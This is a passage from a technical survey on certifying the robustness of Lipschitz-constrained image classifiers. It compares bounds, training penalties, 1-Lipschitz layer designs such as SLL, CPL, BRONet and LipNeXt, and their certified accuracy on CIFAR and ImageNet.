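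| LipSDP-Neuron | Slope limits of each neuron | Consequences that no weighted sum of the slope inequalities can prove | Semidefinite program, one multiplier per hidden neuron | 1 | 2 |
| ϑ | Slope limits of each neuron | Nothing else | NP-hard; 2ⁿ patterns for n hidden neurons | 1 | 2 |
| WᵀW ⪯ T, residual layers | Slope limits of each neuron | How layers line up | One T per layer, from a norm or row sums | – | – |
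| True constant | The whole function, with biases | Nothing | NP-hard | 1 | 1 |

The row for WᵀW ⪯ T has no values for networks A and B because the condition is a rule for building layers with a Lipschitz bound of 1, and these networks have fixed weights and no skip connection.

The frameworks also differ in the norms they support. The quadratic inequality requires an inner product, so LipSDP applies directly only to the Euclidean norm and its weighted versions. Fazlyab and colleagues convert their bound to other norms by multiplying it by a power of the dimension. Pintore and Després prove the bound θ for every ℓᵖ norm, so θ needs no such factor.

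## What tighter bounds change in trained networks

Researchers disagree about what to do when the product bound is too large. Many look for better certificates, which is the aim of most of the methods described so far. Kuang and colleagues quote seven earlier works that call the bound loose, conservative or very large, but they keep it and change the network instead, because training against the bound can make it nearly exact.

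The two views partly concern different networks. For a network that is already trained, a better certificate can prove more robustness than the product bound does, but it cannot make the network more robust. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives this as the reason for combining verification with a penalty on the product bound. For a network that has not yet been trained, training can change how loose the bound is.

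### Putting the bound in the loss

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, the best-known method of this kind. GloRo includes the product bound in the training loss, so gradient descent reduces the bound along with the classification errors. To measure how loose the bound was, Leino and colleagues compared it with a lower estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate was practically 0% of the bound in ordinarily trained networks and between 6% and 35% in GloRo networks. Since the global constant is at least as large as any local one, the GloRo bounds were at most about 17 times the global constant in the worst case and 3 times in the best. The CIFAR-10 experiments with LipLT, described earlier, are consistent with these results.

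Leino and colleagues also prove that a global bound is enough in principle if points of different classes are at least 2ε apart. For two classes A and B, the function

s(x) = ½ (distance from x to B − distance from x to A)

shows why. Each distance is nonexpansive, so s is too. At a point of A, s is at least ε, so no perturbation shorter than ε can change its sign. Nothing about the global constant prevents a certificate of radius ε, provided that a network can represent such a function and prove its bound.

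GloRo networks outperformed BCP, although BCP uses a tighter local bound in both training and testing. Local bounds can also be slow to evaluate. Araujo and colleagues report that certifying the Tiny-ImageNet validation set with one local method took 41 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 8 seconds for a network of SLL layers.

### Why a penalty can tighten the bound

Kuang and colleagues explain the effect with their result on deep linear networks: if the square matrices W₁, …, W_m multiply to the identity, the product bound is 1 only when each matrix stretches all directions equally. The main step of the proof is short. Since W_{m−1} ⋯ W₁ is the inverse of W_m, a product bound of 1 implies

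1 ≥ ‖W_m‖ ‖W_{m−1} ⋯ W₁‖ = ‖W_m‖ ‖W_m⁻¹‖.

The right-hand side is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W_m, so these must be equal. The same argument then applies to the remaining matrices.

For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (3, ½) and (⅓, 2) multiply to the identity but have a product bound of 6. Raising each diagonal entry to the power s leaves the function unchanged and lowers the bound to 6ˢ, which falls to 1 as s goes to 0. Large networks usually have many weight settings that compute almost the same function, so Kuang and colleagues expect training to find such paths. They offer this as an explanation of the GloRo result, but their theorem does not cover nonlinear networks.

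With ReLU, a penalty can remove all of network B's looseness for inputs between −5 and 5, because B's function on that interval can also be written as ReLU(x + 5) − 5, which has a product bound of 1. Network A computes |x|, and any network with one hidden ReLU layer that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2. A penalty can therefore lower A's bound only by changing the function the network computes.

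### Cosine and sine instead of ReLU

Kuang and colleagues therefore change the activation as well. Their "quadrature" activation replaces each number t with the pair (cos t, sin t). The derivative of this pair, (−sin t, cos t), always has length 1, whereas ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs.

The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) = (w₁ sin b₁ + w₂ sin b₂) cos x + (w₁ cos b₁ + w₂ cos b₂) sin x.

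In the new form, shifting a neuron changes its outgoing weights, which the product bound includes. In the earlier example, 2d sine neurons cancelled each other because of their biases, but the product bound was still 2d. With the new form, both coefficients are zero, and so is the bound. Each neuron also has a trainable scale λ and computes λ cos(t/λ) and λ sin(t/λ). Changing λ changes the function but not the bound.

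To reach a target bound L*, training minimizes the ordinary loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps, the program multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to L*, so μ grows while the bound is above L* and shrinks while it is below.

Kuang and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten targets between 10 and 100. The table shows the training loss for five of them. The methods in the two right-hand columns use the penalty, and the others satisfy the target by construction.

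| L* | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU | Cosine–sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
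| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest at the other three. Plain ReLU with the penalty had a lower loss than sandwich layers at the three largest targets, although sandwich layers cover every network that LipSDP can certify with positive multipliers. But at L* = 10, the ReLU network's loss was more than seven times that of sandwich layers.

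The small targets matter more for certification. Dividing the scores by L* gives a nonexpansive network, so changing L* only changes how the loss depends on the margins of nonexpansive networks. An image with a margin of 0.2 after this division has a certified radius of 0.14. Its loss is about e⁻²⁰ with L* = 100, so a larger margin barely lowers the loss, but with L* = 10 it is about e⁻², and a larger margin still lowers it noticeably.

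The test was also limited to networks with hidden layers of 100 neurons. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the large differences in training loss had little effect on accuracy on new images. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy. The losses for the two penalty methods are averages over only the training steps that met the target. One final cosine–sine network exceeded its target by 0.23%.

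In a second experiment, which separates the effects of the activation and the penalty more clearly, penalizing the product bound helped only with a suitable activation. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, and required them to be nonexpansive in a norm learned during training. The baseline was principal component analysis, the best linear method. Cosine–sine networks had 12% to 24% lower training error than this baseline. ReLU networks with the same penalty never beat it, and with 64 numbers their error was 14% higher. CPL, SLL and MaxMin networks were all within 1% of the baseline.

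### The SLL correction

Most comparisons of 1-Lipschitz layers use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 × 32 colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42) for pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a level each.

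Araujo and colleagues introduced SLL in 2023 and reported higher certified accuracy than AOL and CPL at every radius. But their code did not match their theorem. The formula for T contains the ratios qⱼ/qᵢ, and to avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁶ only to the denominator.

A layer with one ReLU neuron shows the effect. The correct layer has slope −1 where the neuron is on. With the extra term, the slope becomes

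−1 − 2 · 10⁻⁶/q.

For q = 1, this is −1.000002, which is almost harmless, but for q = 10⁻⁶ it is −3. Multiplying every q by the same number has no effect in the correct formula, but in the code, making them all smaller allowed the layers to stretch distances while the certificate was still based on a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Kai Hu of Carnegie Mellon University noticed the problem, and Araujo and colleagues published a correction in October 2023. They replaced each q with its exponential, which is never zero, and retrained the networks. The table gives accuracy and certified accuracy in percent. SLL and CPL have 236 million parameters here, and AOL has 136 million.

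| Data | Network | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |
| | SLL, first version | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| | SLL, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| | CPL | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 | – |
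| | SLL, first version | 46.5 | 36.5 | 29.0 | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| | SLL, corrected | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 | 8.3 |

After the correction, SLL still leads on CIFAR-100, but AOL is better on CIFAR-10 at every radius except the smallest. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since newer networks are much more accurate.

Attacking the networks did not reveal the mistake. On CIFAR-10, the original SLL network withstood a standard set of attacks at radius 108/255 on 60.2% of the test images, well above the incorrect certified figure of 51.3%. An attack can expose a false certificate only by finding a perturbation that the certificate rules out, and it can easily fail to find one even when the bound is wrong. Checking the Lipschitz constants of the finished layers is a more direct test.

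LOT has a problem similar to SLL's. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang et al., 2025) found that LOT, which computes an inverse square root by iteration, can produce matrices that are not orthogonal even in 64-bit arithmetic, for example when training starts from a common random initialization instead of the identity.

### Comparing layers under equal conditions

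Published results for different layers often come from networks of different sizes, trained with different losses for different lengths of time. In 2024, Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the same architecture, loss and optimizer for every method. Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor, after 16 trial runs to choose the learning rate and weight decay. The networks had between 1.5 million and 100 million parameters. The table shows each method's best certified accuracy at radius 36/255, in percent. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes at higher resolution, and BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution from several small orthogonal matrices.

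| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

CPL beat SLL on all four datasets, although SLL's extra trainable numbers qᵢ give it more flexibility in choosing T. Prach and colleagues suspect that skip connections and starting values close to the identity matter more than this flexibility. They recommend CPL overall because it has high certified accuracy and needs little computation. The largest networks were often not the best, because they completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours.

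Lai and colleagues made another controlled comparison that bears directly on the dispute about the product bound. They started from LiResNet, which has ordinary convolutions and a training loss that includes the product of the block constants. They then replaced the convolutions with six kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer, using the same loss and additional training images from a generative model. At radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for their own layer, while the original network reached 78.1%. On CIFAR-100, the original network reached 48.9% and the best layer 49.1%. The comparison is not perfectly even, since memory limits restricted LOT to two backbone layers and two other methods to six, while the rest had twelve. Still, networks trained with the product-bound penalty performed practically as well as those built from exactly orthogonal layers.

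The new layer of Lai and colleagues is a block reflector:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it is always orthogonal. The formula requires no iteration. In operator terms, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is a projection, which is firmly nonexpansive, and W takes the full step x − 2F(x), just as the residual layers do. A single block reflector cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. For example, it cannot rotate the plane by 90°, although two of them in a row can.

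The training loss can affect certified accuracy more than the choice of layer. Lai and colleagues argue that a nonexpansive network cannot enlarge the margins of all training images at once, so their loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins. On ImageNet, this loss raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing the pooling layer then raised it to 37.1%, and adding block reflectors raised it to 37.6%. The loss therefore accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 percentage points gained, and the block reflectors for 0.5.

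### Scaling up to ImageNet

The largest 1-Lipschitz networks so far are those in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Earlier methods compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step. LipNeXt trains the orthogonal matrix X directly, replacing it at each step with X exp(Δ), which stays orthogonal because Δᵀ = −Δ. Because the steps are small, two to four terms of the exponential series after the identity are usually enough. A singular value decomposition removes the accumulated error once per epoch.

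LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one pixel instead. The paper omits a condition on image size that the theorem needs. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) also preserves all distances. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the statement is true if the image is at least five pixels wide and high. Preserving distances requires that when the kernel is multiplied entry by entry with any shifted copy of itself, the products add up to zero. If the kernel had several nonzero entries, shifting the copy so that its first nonzero entry met the original's last would leave exactly one nonzero product, so the sum could not be zero.

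The next table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from block reflectors. The last four columns are percentages, and the last three are certified accuracies.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 |
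| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 55.2 |

Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at the smallest radius, far more than the 1.9 points between the best and worst layers in the controlled comparison. Without these images, the larger LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at 36/255 but lower at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, from 2022, still has higher certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%) than either LipNeXt model, but its ordinary accuracy is about ten points lower.

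On ImageNet, the results are:

| Radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8 | 14.2 |
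| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At the small radius, the largest LipNeXt is only 0.5 points ahead of a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has less than a twentieth as many parameters. At radius 1, LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by 8.2 points. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so no single network achieves both results.

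Width helped more reliably than depth. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave 26.8%.

### Why activations with α = 1 do well

In the operator framework, a smaller averagedness constant α lowers the bound θ. MaxMin, the two-neuron GroupSort, has α = 1, so θ is no better than the product bound. Yet Prach and colleagues used MaxMin in every network they compared, and Lai and colleagues write that it works better than ReLU in Lipschitz networks.

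Bounding a given network differs from designing one. For fixed weights, a small α makes it possible to prove a smaller bound. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the bound is already fixed at 1, and a good activation lets the network's Lipschitz constant get as close to 1 as possible. With layer norms of 1, the ReLU version of network A computes only |x|/2. MaxMin can compute |x| with the matrices (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which also have norm 1. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin changes this to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer returns |x|.

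More depth does not help ReLU in this case. Consider a ReLU network with one output in which every weight matrix has norm at most 1, and suppose that its gradient has length 1 wherever it exists. The gradient is the row W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ D₁W₁, where each Dₖ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. No factor can lengthen a row, so none may shorten it. Each Dₖ preserves the length of a row only if it leaves the row unchanged, so we can drop every Dₖ from the product, and the gradient is W_m ⋯ W₁ at every input. The network is therefore linear and cannot compute |x|. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* used this limitation to motivate GroupSort.

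ReLU's small α is still useful inside larger building blocks. It lets sandwich layers use weight matrices with norms above 1 and makes the full step of residual layers such as CPL nonexpansive.

The linear layers do not have to preserve distances exactly. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL and SLL layers, which can shrink distances. CPL also outperformed the orthogonal Cayley layers on every dataset they tested. One reason may be that training makes these layers nearly orthogonal anyway, as Hu and colleagues note.

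LipNeXt uses a simpler activation, which applies the absolute value to a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = ½, this is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation, because the maximum and minimum of a and b depend only on a + b and |a − b|. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 72.7% with MaxMin, 73.2% with β = ¾ and 72.5% with the absolute value on every channel. These small differences cannot be explained by α, which is 1 for any β above 0.

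### What nonexpansive networks can approximate

A Lipschitz limit does not by itself make a classifier less accurate. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network nonexpansive and leaves every prediction unchanged. The limit restricts the margins, so the question is whether networks can approximate the nonexpansive functions with the largest margins.

Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, proves that one hidden layer is enough to approximate every L-Lipschitz function on a bounded set to any accuracy, if the only constraint is that the network's true Lipschitz constant is at most L. The result holds for networks with a single output and an activation that is either ReLU or any continuously differentiable function that is not a polynomial. The proof shrinks the target function slightly and smooths it, so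 that its slopes stay a little below L. A wide enough network can closely approximate both the values and the slopes of this smooth function, and the gap below L is large enough that the error in the slopes doesn't push the network's constant above L. The necessary width depends on the accuracy but not on the particular function.

These networks have no practical certificate. Network A, for example, has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but its product bound cannot fall below 2. Theorems for networks with limits on each layer are therefore more useful for certification. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* gives the first such result, for GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights.

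*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* proves that networks of residual layers with ReLU can exactly represent every nonexpansive piecewise linear function with one output, provided both width and depth can grow. Such a function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1, up to constants, and the residual layers compute these maximums and minimums two numbers at a time. The first linear map has no norm limit of its own, and the theorem only considers networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is again hard to check.

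The result for fixed width d + 3 avoids this problem by limiting every layer, but it splits each hidden vector into three single numbers and a block of d numbers, and measures the vector by the largest Euclidean length among these four parts. The first layer may therefore copy the input into several parts. If a is a unit vector, the map from x to (aᵀx, aᵀx, 0, x) satisfies the theorem's condition, although it stretches some Euclidean distances by √3. So the theorem does not directly apply to networks such as LipNeXt, in which every layer is nonexpansive in the Euclidean norm.
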